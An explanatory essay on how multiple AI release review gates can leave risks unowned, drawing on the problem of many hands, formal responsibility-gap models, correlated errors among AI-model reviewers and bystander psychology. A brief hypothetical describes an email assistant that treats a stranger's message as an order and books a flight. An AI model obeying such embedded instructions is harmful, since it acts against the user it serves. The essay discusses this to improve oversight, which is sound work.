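# How separate review gates can leave the risks of an AI deployment without an owner

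## What are review gates, and what is the problem of many hands?

A review gate is a required approval that a system must pass before it moves to the next stage of development or goes out to users. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually set up several gates before a release, as do many organisations that buy them. Each gate covers one part of the system or one kind of risk, and specialists in that area decide whether the system may go forward. These gates catch many faults, but all the reviewers can do their assigned jobs and approve the system while nobody is responsible for a serious risk. Political philosophers have studied a closely related problem since 1980 under the name "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed.

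### A typical chain of gates

The names and order of reviews differ between organisations, and some reviews run at the same time. Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that reads a customer's email and can book travel on the customer's card.

Privacy reviewers ask what personal data the assistant collects, on what legal ground, how long the company keeps the data and who can see them. Security reviewers ask whether an outsider could steal data or take control, and whether the assistant has more access than it needs. Lawyers look at contracts, licences, consumer law and advertising claims. Safety testers try to make the underlying model produce dangerous instructions or other harmful content. (Developers of the most capable models may also have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from those models.) Product reviewers check how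 well the assistant works, including how often it books the wrong flight, how slow it is and whether customers come back.

The last gate is the go/no-go decision on whether to release the system. A senior manager or a committee normally makes it, often with little more than a summary of the earlier results. None of the five groups that gave approval examined the assistant as a whole, so their combined approvals don't establish whether the whole assistant is safe. A safety case would address this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

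Now suppose that a stranger sends the customer an email that says "book the next flight to Lisbon", and the assistant treats this as an order. Reading email and booking flights on request are each harmless enough, but combining them is dangerous. This is an interaction risk, which arises from a combination of parts and is not visible in any part alone. Security teams now know this trick, and many would catch it. But a security team seeing it for the first time could treat it as a quirk of the model, while the safety testers treated it as a matter of access rights.

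Organisations still have decent reasons to divide review. One is expertise. The Alan Turing Institute's *Collective and Distributed Responsibility*, which is teaching material, calls distributed roles necessary in large AI projects, because a working system takes many skills and because teams reuse other people's datasets and rent other people's models. Review also takes different skills, and somebody who can judge a data-retention period can seldom judge an attack on a neural network. Another reason is independence, since a reviewer outside the product team has less to lose by refusing. Parallel reviews also save time. The law requires some reviews as well. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, obliges an organisation to assess high-risk processing of personal data before it begins, and to seek the advice of its data protection officer if it has one.

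So the slices follow professions, departments and statutes. Nothing guarantees that harms will follow the same lines.

### Approving, advising and owning

People involved in a release can be approvers, advisers or risk owners. An approver is a person or group whose approval the release needs, but who need not answer for the system afterwards. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-makers may overrule. The data protection officer is an adviser in this sense, because the duty to comply stays with the organisation. A risk owner is a named person who must ensure that the organisation manages a given risk, has the power and means to do so, and answers for the result. Someone listed as the owner in a spreadsheet but given no budget or authority does not qualify. A risk without an owner is an unowned risk, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

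Much of the confusion between these roles comes from the word "responsible", which fits all of them. In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart (2015) distinguish nine meanings of the word, including responsibility as task and responsibility as obligation. A train driver has the task of driving the train. Someone responsible for the passengers' safety has the larger obligation to see that they arrive safely. An approver at a security gate has the task of examining one part of the deployment and giving a verdict, with the authority to say no. That task ends with the verdict, but a risk owner's obligation lasts as long as the risk does, which for a released product means long after the last gate review.

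The same book divides the moral meanings of responsibility into backward-looking and forward-looking ones. Accountability (having to explain what one did), blameworthiness and liability (having to compensate or repair) mainly concern something that has already happened. Obligation is forward-looking, and so is responsibility as a virtue, the disposition to take on duties without waiting for someone to assign them. The two kinds are connected. In the book's example, a shipping company deserves blame for a disaster because it earlier neglected its obligation to hire qualified crew and inspect its equipment. But neither kind reduces to the other, and recording who signed what during a release mostly prepares an organization to answer the backward-looking questions.

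One way to assign a forward-looking obligation, which van de Poel and his co-authors discuss, is to give it to whoever is best placed to bring about the desired result. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this person may have something more valuable to do. The same objection applies when the only engineer who understands a risk is already overworked.

*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) argues that the way companies divide work can leave "holes in responsibility". It describes engineers who see their duty as the quality and safety of one product, and business managers who see theirs as good products and revenue. The engineers may expect managers, liability officers or social-responsibility staff to deal with wider harms, while the ethicists hired to deal with those harms may be in an outside advisory role "without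 real say". The paper does not measure how often such holes occur, but its argument describes a chain of review gates fairly well, because everyone in the chain can defend their view of where their job stops.

### Thompson on public officials

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) notes that many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) says that identifying a responsible person is difficult "even in principle", so the difficulty is not just a matter of missing paperwork.

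Thompson rejected the two usual solutions to the problem of many hands. The hierarchical solution is to blame whoever is at the top, but a leader who could not have prevented the outcome should not be blamed for it. Thompson (2014) points out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that political leaders who ritually "take responsibility" typically suffer little, and that the search for the people who actually erred often stops there. The ritual also occurs in business. Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned soon after the company's emissions cheating came to light in 2015 and, according to Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing.

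The collective response is to blame the organisation. Thompson doesn't object to fining companies, but he objects to blaming only the company, since then either all its members are equally guilty or all go free. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's later work, lists the ordinary moral judgements that this ignores: people who fought a policy bear less responsibility than people who pushed it, and people with more knowledge, access or resources bear more than people with less. Under collective blame, a reviewer who objected in writing and lost the argument is as responsible as one who approved without reading the file.

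Thompson instead continues to assess the responsibility of individual people, using two criteria. People are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The causal criterion is deliberately weak. Its basic form requires only that the outcome would not have happened without the person's act or omission.

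Under this test, every approver counts as a cause of the release, because the release needed every approval and any approver could have stopped it. An approver might reply that a colleague would have signed anyway. Thompson (2017) rejects that excuse in *Designing Responsibility* because if it clears one approver, it clears them all, and no one would count as having caused the release.

Approvers, then, can rarely escape responsibility by denying that they caused the harm, but ignorance might excuse them. They can often truthfully say that a risk fell outside their part of the review and that they had no way of knowing about it, and Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives have a harder time using this excuse, because they can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.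 On this reasoning, the people who designed the chain of gates, and could have seen that it left gaps between reviews, may carry more responsibility than the reviewers who worked within it.

Thompson concedes that individual faults, even added together, may not account for the full harm of an oil spill or a financial crisis. For such cases, Thompson proposes looking forward by appointing particular people to monitor the organisation's structure and to correct its defects or recommend changes. These overseers should be both independent and knowledgeable, which is hard to achieve because people learn about an organisation largely by working in it and having friends there. Thompson also acknowledges the irony of addressing the problem of too many hands by "creating more hands", though with more precise duties. Thompson's arguments and cases support the proposal but don't yet show that appointing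 overseers prevents disasters.

### Many hands in computing and machine learning

Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating software "bugs" as unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products without accepting liability for them. Nissenbaum feared that harms would increasingly occur with no one stepping forward to answer for them, sometimes from evasion and sometimes from honest puzzlement. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper of which Nissenbaum is a co-author, return to the argument for machine learning. They take over from the original essay four levels at which many hands operate:

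1. Companies and other institutions produce software, and inside them no one person is responsible for all the development decisions.
2. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and these often depend on code from outside.
3. The finished system interacts with other software systems, which may be unreliable or may not fit.
4. Hardware contributes too, and it can be hard to tell whether a harm came from the code, the machine or the interface between them.

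All four can operate at once. Cooper and colleagues add two complications from machine learning. The first is the pipeline, the series of steps from framing the problem and choosing data through training and evaluation to monitoring after release. Different people may handle each step, and a bias that enters with the choice of dataset can grow during the choice of model. The second is that developers often build on pre-trained models from large companies. Many people worked on those models too, so the problem of many hands already exists within them. The developer of a general-purpose model may not have said clearly what it is for, and the company that adapts it may not have checked. Even so, Cooper and colleagues see tracing harms through these steps and models as a technical challenge that people can meet.

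Their example for the "bugs" barrier shows how a system can be approved without anyone owning its risks. A hypothetical system for detecting skin cancer tests at 94% accuracy. When it later misses a cancer, its developers can correctly reply that they always expected some errors. But the remaining 6% is a residual risk, meaning a risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Passing the quality gate does not establish who agreed to accept that risk, who monitors whether it grows, or who may withdraw the system if it does.

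### Nobody to blame, or nobody in charge

Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define the problem of many hands more strictly than Thompson does, as a case where the collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of the individuals can. Van de Poel and colleagues have also described it as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that is morally problematic. Whether a gap is morally problematic depends on the purpose of distributing responsibility. A gap may simply mean that no one did wrong if the purpose is to punish fairly, but if the purpose is to keep people safe, it means that something needed for safety is not being done.

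The definition is plausible because a group can hold all the facts needed to foresee a harm while no member holds enough of them to do so. TU Delft's teaching text *The Problem of Many Hands* describes a promising new material for firefighters' clothing that becomes carcinogenic on contact with washing powder. An employee dies of cancer. Four people played a part, including the director who hired the designer and the person in charge of cleaning the outfits, but none of them is individually responsible for the death.

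Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harmful outcome occurs and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for it, and formal models can state exactly when that happens. In writing on AI, the phrase often has a narrower meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* traces to Andreas Matthias. He argued in 2004 that the less people can control or intervene in a machine's behaviour, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) replies that such gaps reduce either to the problem of many hands or to the old question of whether groups can be responsible agents. The reply is persuasive for a chain of gates, at least insofar as a risk can fall between two reviewers even if the software is entirely predictable.

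A responsibility gap exists when nobody deserves blame for harm that has already happened, while an unowned risk is one that nobody is managing before any harm occurs. Either can occur without the other. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* credits van de Poel and Zwart with dividing the problem of many hands along corresponding lines, into backward-looking and forward-looking varieties.

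Suppose that a named doctor owns the residual risk of the skin-cancer system, checks its error rate every week and can switch it off. The rate stays acceptable, but the system still misses one patient's cancer. The doctor, as the risk's owner, must explain what happened, but has done nothing wrong, and perhaps nobody else has either. The reverse could happen with the travel assistant, where no one owned the risk from strangers' emails. If a stranger's email causes harm, and it turns out that the head of product had read two warnings about the danger and deleted them, it is easy to decide whom to blame, but the blame comes too late to protect anyone. If no stranger ever sends a harmful email, there is no harm and no one to blame, but the risk still has no owner for as long as the product is on sale.

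## How can every gate approve a system that is unsafe as a whole?

In a hypothetical case, a city council launches an online assistant that advises residents on welfare benefits. It stores what residents tell it so they don't have to repeat themselves, and it can fill in and file claims for them. Five groups of reviewers approve it before launch.

| Gate | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Residents consent to the memory and can read, correct or delete it |
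| Security | Only the resident can log in, and the assistant can reach only that resident's account |
| Legal | A notice warns residents that the advice may be wrong and tells them to check their claims |
| Model testing | The assistant answers 97% of test questions correctly, each in a new conversation with the memory switched off |
| Product | Trial users give the assistant 4.6 stars out of 5 |

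In March a resident tells the assistant that she lives alone with two children. In August her partner, who has a job, moves in. In October she asks the assistant to renew her housing claim, and it files the claim using the household details it stored in March. The council overpays her for months and then demands the money back. Hundreds of other residents get similar demands.

All five findings were true and remained true after the letters went out. The reviewers did what the council had asked.

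### Ways past the gates

The simplest explanation is that the risk fell outside every gate's scope. The council asked no one to check whether a remembered fact was still correct when the assistant used it. The privacy reviewers came closest, because the General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. But their checklist covered that duty by asking whether residents could correct the record, which they could. Adding a question to the checklist would fix this, but someone would have to think of it first. Checklists are mostly based on statutes and past failures, and an assistant that files claims from memory may be too new to have prompted either.

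The fault is also an interaction risk, because it requires both the assistant's memory and its ability to file claims. If the assistant had a memory but could only talk, an outdated fact would lead to a wrong answer, and the resident could object that she no longer lives alone. Without a memory, it would have to ask about her household before each claim and would file what she had just said. With both features, it files the claim using the outdated fact, even though nobody has stated that fact that day. Model testing could not reveal this because the testers kept the memory off, a reasonable choice since results are easier to repeat when every conversation starts from nothing. Testing every combination of features would also be hard, since a product with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

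In their notice, the lawyers tell residents to check their claims, which helps only if residents see the claims first. The lawyers had seen an early design with a summary screen and assumed the screen would stay. The product team removed it because trial users found it tedious, and thought this was safe because the lawyers had written a notice. Each team relied on the other's work as a safeguard without checking with the other team. A reviewer who reads only one of the two files will find nothing wrong in it.

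Small residual risks can add up even when reviewers know about all of them. Suppose each of the five teams accepts a different defect that spoils 1% of claims. This is within each team's own limit, but nobody has set a limit for the total. If the defects occur independently, the share of claims with at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. On 40,000 claims a year, that makes 1,960 spoiled claims, although each team accepted only 400. The assumption of independence matters little, because the share cannot exceed 5% and falls to 1% only if all five defects affect the same claims.

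Finally, the system may change after the approvals. Suppose the memory kept facts for only 30 days when the reviewers saw it, too short a time for many households' circumstances to change. Two months after launch, residents complain about repeating themselves, and an engineer raises the limit to two years. The council's rules class this as a minor change because it alters one number in a settings file, so no gate reviews it. A supplier can also alter the underlying model, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. Even an unchanged assistant can go out of date if the benefit rules change in April.

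One failure can fit several of these explanations, but they call for different repairs. A longer checklist helps with a risk that people can name in advance, but not with a setting that changes in the third month.

### The arithmetic of five gates

Several imperfect checks can combine into one very good check, which is a large part of the case for having gates. If five gates each catch 90% of some kind of fault, a fault gets past all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that reviewers at every gate are looking for that kind of fault, and that a miss at one gate does not make a miss at the next more likely. It also assumes that people review just as hard when they know that four other teams are reviewing too, which psychologists have reason to doubt.

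The assumption that every reviewer is looking for the fault doesn't hold for the outdated household record. It is in nobody's slice, so a reviewer will notice it only by luck. If the chance of that is 5% at each gate, the fault passes all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. Adding more gates of the same sort hardly helps. It would take 14 gates in total to bring the probability below 50%, and 225 to bring it back to 1 in 100,000. Making one of the existing teams responsible for the fault, if that team then catches it 90% of the time, cuts the probability from 77% to about 8% (0.95⁴ × 0.1).

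The 5% is a guess, but even if each reviewer had a 20% chance of noticing a fault outside their slice, about a third of such faults would still get through.

A similar calculation applies to the person making the go/no-go decision, who reads five favourable reports and is 90% confident in each. If the reports are independent, that person's confidence that all five are right should be 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 50%, if the possible errors never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. The decision-maker can easily feel 90% confident overall when the justified figure may be little more than 50%. The 59% also covers only what the five reports assess, and none of them includes the household record.

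### Reviewers who miss the same things

The assumption that misses are independent is hard to satisfy in practice because reviewers work from the same material. All five of the council's teams read a design document that the product team wrote. Suppose that in 2% of projects this document omits the feature that causes the fault, so no reviewer can spot it. Then about 1 fault in 50 gets through, instead of 1 in 100,000. Using better reviewers, or more of them, would not lower that figure if they all read the same document.

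Something similar happens when AI models do the reviewing, as they increasingly do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two reviewers will both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which each reviewer accepts false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The rate of joint acceptance is

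p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two reviewers have error rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept a false claim with probability p₁p₂ when their errors are independent, and more often when they tend to make the same errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the probability is 0.5% for independent errors. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors raises it to 2.1%, about four times as high. If the weaker reviewer makes every error that the better one makes, the probability is 5%, because the weaker reviewer catches nothing that the better one misses.

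Gorbett and colleagues measured an error correlation of roughly 0.25 when they had 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, judge the same true and false statements. On average, a pair of models jointly accepted 13% of the false ones. Pairing models from different families, meaning lines of models from different developers, lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in tests that used readings of the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Yet joint acceptance of false statements fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of taking the readings it rose slightly. Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest comes from how often each model is wrong by itself. Making the second reviewer more accurate may therefore prevent more joint errors than choosing one that is different from the first.

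Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the verdicts of nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Even when the nine agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9% of the time. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of people, which is a debatable standard for items on which people themselves disagree.

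Measuring reviewers two at a time can understate how often they all miss the same fault. Three reviewers can each miss half of all faults, with no correlation between any two of them, and all three may miss the same quarter of the faults or have no misses in common. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and measures the effect on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model that used every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Because the 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

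Benefits advice is largely a matter of law, and models often make the same mistakes there too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasting, where the errors of three well-known models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Better models may not be more independent either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors agreed more as their accuracy rose.

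All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and none tested a release review. In a real review, the models would also read the same design document, which would probably raise the correlation. If the council's five teams all use one model to summarise that document, their five approvals provide much less information than five separate reviews would.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models each statement along with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both, they must share at least one error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It cannot detect the error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, because without the right answers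 they look the same as two reviewers who are both correct.

### A majority for every part and none for the whole

So far, the council's reviewers have all lacked some information. A group can also make a bad decision when its members have all the information they need and reason well.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a company whose employees own it and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the purchase, even though two of the three accept each condition. Legal scholars had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges, and its general form is known as the discursive dilemma.

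The council's go/no-go committee could easily end up in this position. Suppose its three members agree to release the assistant only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

| Member | Is the memory reliable enough? | Is the filing reliable enough? | Will residents catch the remaining errors? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
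| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A chair who goes through the agenda item by item will record three approvals and announce the launch, but a chair who asks only "should we release it?" will hear three refusals. List and Pettit call the first approach premise-driven and the second conclusion-driven.

They also prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their proof covers fixed rules that turn members' yes-or-no judgements on connected questions into group judgements. The rule must work for every combination of individually rational views and treat all members alike. It must also treat all questions alike, so that the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. No rule that meets these conditions can guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete, free of contradiction and inclusive of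 everything that follows from them.

Groups avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. Discussion may bring members' views close enough together that the problem doesn't arise. The group may let one person decide. Or it may vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows from them, which treats the conclusion differently from the other questions.

A chain of review gates does not meet two of the theorem's conditions. The security team alone decides on security, so members do not have equal say, and the release follows from the approvals without a separate vote. The theorem therefore poses no problem for such a chain, and its decisions will be consistent with each other. But nobody's judgement of the whole system affects the release, and possibly nobody forms one.

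A direct vote on release is safer in one respect, because it never passes a system that a premise-by-premise vote would stop. When release depends on every premise, anyone who votes for release must accept all of them, so a majority for release guarantees a majority for each premise. The reverse does not hold, as the table shows, so a direct vote can also stop systems that a premise-by-premise vote would pass. But A may be wrong about the filing, B about the memory and C about the residents, in which case the committee blocks a sound system. A direct vote also leaves the developers with little to work on, since a majority rejected each objection.

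The direct vote might also lead a member who has to answer for the whole system to ask what the gates have left out. The theorem does not cover this use, since in List and Pettit's examples everyone agrees on which questions settle the matter. The council's original five gates did not cover every question needed to settle whether the assistant was safe, since all five findings were true and it was still unsafe.

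### Who could have stopped it?

After the letters go out, the council will want to know who could have prevented the mistake. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, offer an exact test. They consider people who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones have done. A formula, written γ, states which combinations of actions are acceptable. A person is responsible for an unacceptable result if, given the earlier actions, they had some action that would have guaranteed an acceptable one no matter what the later people did. In symbols, person *i* could have guaranteed this if

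∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ,

where each v stands for one person's choice. It reads: there is a choice for person *i* such that, for every choice by everyone after them, γ is true.

This formal definition makes precise the old idea that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known statement of that principle in a 1969 article arguing against it. The traditional principle treats the condition as necessary for responsibility, while the formal definition treats it as sufficient. Being responsible in this sense is very different from being to blame.

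Two of the council's gates are enough to show how the test works. Either team can refuse.

```
Privacy
├─ refuses ───→ no release
└─ approves ──→ Model testing
                ├─ refuses ───→ no release
                └─ approves ──→ release, wrong claims
```

If both teams approve the release and harm follows, both are responsible, because either could have prevented the release by refusing. With five gates and five vetoes, all five teams are responsible, as they would be under Thompson's causal criterion. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) describes the same structure in the American colonies, where a bill needed the approval of both the assembly and the king. When more than one person is responsible for a result, this literature calls it diffusion of responsibility. The term here means that several people could each have stopped the result,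 regardless of how they felt or how hard they worked. This may start a "circle of blame" among them.

So an ordinary chain of vetoes can produce a responsibility gap over a repair, though not over a bad release. Suppose the council could correct the assistant by letting it consult tax records, which requires permission from the privacy team and then money from the finance office.

```
Privacy
├─ refuses ───→ no repair, wrong claims continue
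└─ approves ──→ Finance
                ├─ refuses ───→ no repair, wrong claims continue
                └─ approves ──→ repair
```

If the privacy team refuses, the wrong claims continue. The team could not have guaranteed the repair, since finance might have said no, and finance never got to decide. By the formal test nobody is responsible, which leaves a gap. If privacy approves and finance refuses, there is no gap, because finance could have secured the repair. Jiang and Naumov discuss an example with the same form, in which a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if both a state board and the governor support it. The board refuses and the prisoner dies, but neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed clemency.

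Many readers will feel that the board is still responsible, because its refusal decided the outcome. Jiang and Naumov recognise that it would be under other definitions. Even so, the contrast between the trees usefully shows that requiring many approvals lets many people stop a release without giving anyone the power to make a repair happen.

The order of decisions can also affect who is responsible. In another of their examples, a dance team must send a man and a woman in matching colours, and Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes without consulting one another. If no colours match, there is a gap, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. Had Ann chosen first, both men would be responsible, because either could have matched her. Had she chosen last, only she would be responsible. But no order removes the gap in the clemency case, or diffusion that already exists when everyone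 acts at once.

Some theorems in this field seem to support putting one person in charge. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone can see the earlier moves has no responsibility gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship". This means that every possible sequence of moves includes a point where one person can secure either outcome alone. Their example is a dean who can decide a matter or pass it to a committee that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, so none of them is responsible for it, but the dean is, even after delegating. An executive who could have made the release decision but sent it to a committee is in the same position.

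The result depends on which outcomes need a responsible person. Naumov and Tao require one whether the decision is yes or no. Jiang and Naumov require one only when the outcome is unacceptable, and they stress that many procedures without a dictator then have no gaps. The council's chain of vetoes is one such procedure if an unsafe release is the only unacceptable outcome. If holding back a useful assistant is also unacceptable, the gap returns, because no single team can guarantee a release.

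Responsibility also depends on what the reviewers know. Naumov and Tao consider someone who must draw one of two straws without seeing which is short. One draw would win, but the person cannot tell which, so it seems wrong to hold them responsible for losing. They therefore propose that a person is responsible only if they also knew how to prevent the result. All five teams on the council would still be responsible under this test, because a reviewer with a veto always knows one sure way to prevent an unsafe release, which is to refuse everything. This changes if wrongly blocking a safe system also counts as a failure. A reviewer who cannot tell safe from unsafe then has no choice that they know to be right, which leaves a gap in responsibility. That case is closer to how reviewers would describe their position, and to the excuse of ignorance that Thompson allows.

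Jiang and Naumov's main theorems show how hard it is to detect gaps and diffusion. When a short formula describes the procedure, deciding whether it is free of diffusion is "Π₂-complete" and deciding whether it is free of gaps is "Π₃-complete". Computer scientists believe problems with these labels are even harder than NP-complete ones, so there is probably no fast method that works for every procedure. The council can still check its own procedure easily, because five gates that each approve or reject have only 32 possible combinations, which one person could check in an afternoon. The difficulty grows with the number of participants and the complexity of the rules, so it might matter for large networks of automated approvals.

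Passing such a check would not have protected the council, because whoever writes the formula must already know which outcomes are unacceptable. None of the five teams had thought that a claim might be filed using last spring's facts.

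## Why do reviewers leave problems to one another?

Sometimes a reviewer half-notices a problem and leaves it alone. Suppose one of the council's privacy reviewers had wondered whether a fact from March would still be true in October, seen that the checklist didn't ask, and assumed that the model testers were dealing with it. The testers, who had switched the memory off, might have assumed the same about the privacy team. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act. (This is not the formal sense in which Jiang and Naumov use the phrase.)

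### Bystanders in an emergency

John Darley and Bibb Latané ran the classic experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), with students in New York. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one speaker began to have what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Of the 13 students who thought that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% among the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among the 13 who thought four others were. The students who stayed put were still concerned. Many were trembling and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

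The victim's chance of getting help is higher than any one listener's chance of giving it. If five listeners each help with probability 31% and decide independently, the probability that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. With two listeners at 62% each, it is 86%. So the extra listeners made little difference to the victim's chance of getting help.

In another experiment that year, Latané and Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported it. When two actors in the room ignored the smoke, only one student in ten reported it. These students seem to have taken the actors' calm as a sign that there was no danger, which is a different mistake from expecting somebody else to deal with it. A reviewer who opens a file that already has four approvals could make either mistake.

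Later research supports the effect on individuals but is more encouraging about groups. Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, though the difference was smaller in dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, and intervention was more likely when more people were there. One reviewer speaking up may also be enough for a release, but a fault can be harder to notice than a street fight because each reviewer may see only a small part of it.

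### Two people checking the same thing

Reviewers, unlike bystanders, have an assigned duty. Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technische Universität Berlin, tested something closer to review in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants cross-checked an automated process, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. Together, two such partners found no more failures than one person did. Psychologists call this reduced effort on a shared task social loafing. It disappeared when partners expected feedback on their own performance, and those pairs did better than one person alone.

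A second checker can still help when loafing makes each checker find 25% fewer failures. If each finds a share *q* of the failures, and they miss things independently, the pair finds 1 − (1 − *q*)². Someone who finds 89% alone would drop to 67%, and two people at 67% would together find 89%, so the second person adds nothing. Someone who finds 40% alone would drop to 30%, but the pair would still find 51%. Loafing therefore does the most damage where individual checkers are already good. With five checkers, each could fall from 90% to 37% before the group did worse than one person at 90%. That holds only if all five look for the same fault and miss it independently, which reviewers at separate gates seldom do.

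The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with marks around the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session but left out five defects in the last quarter. On average, students working alone found 4.2 of these five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

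Both groups spent about the same time on each board, looked at about as much of it, and said they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the second group looked with less attention. If so, a manager who audits reviewers by the hours they spend or the pages they open would not notice the problem. But the result is statistically weak, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. The robot and a student together also did far better than a student alone, because the robot's marks covered 95% of all the defects, while students working alone found about 80%.

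*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) found less loafing. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E. In the first experiment, with 60 people, second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. Nobody loafed, and pairs found 71% of the targets, against 40% for people working alone. In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks from a partner who seemed excellent. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, but the gap between 7.0 and 7.6 could be chance. When the marks stopped in the last quarter, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone.

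Workload may be one reason for the difference. In an earlier study by Cymek and Manzey (2022), participants had other tasks at the same time, and second checkers who could see a reliable partner's ratings checked substantially less. Another study that Cymek describes, by Conte and Jacobs (1997), used a task much like document review. Second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. People who review AI releases usually have other work and think well of their colleagues, so these less encouraging results may apply better to them.

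### Trained staff with formal duties

Most participants in the Berlin experiments were students, and they knew they were being studied. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek calls the laboratory setting the main limitation of the robot study and wants tests with skilled workers in real workplaces. The researchers expect a greater loss of motivation there, at least in long, routine shifts with little feedback. But professionals may have a licence to lose, which could keep them careful.

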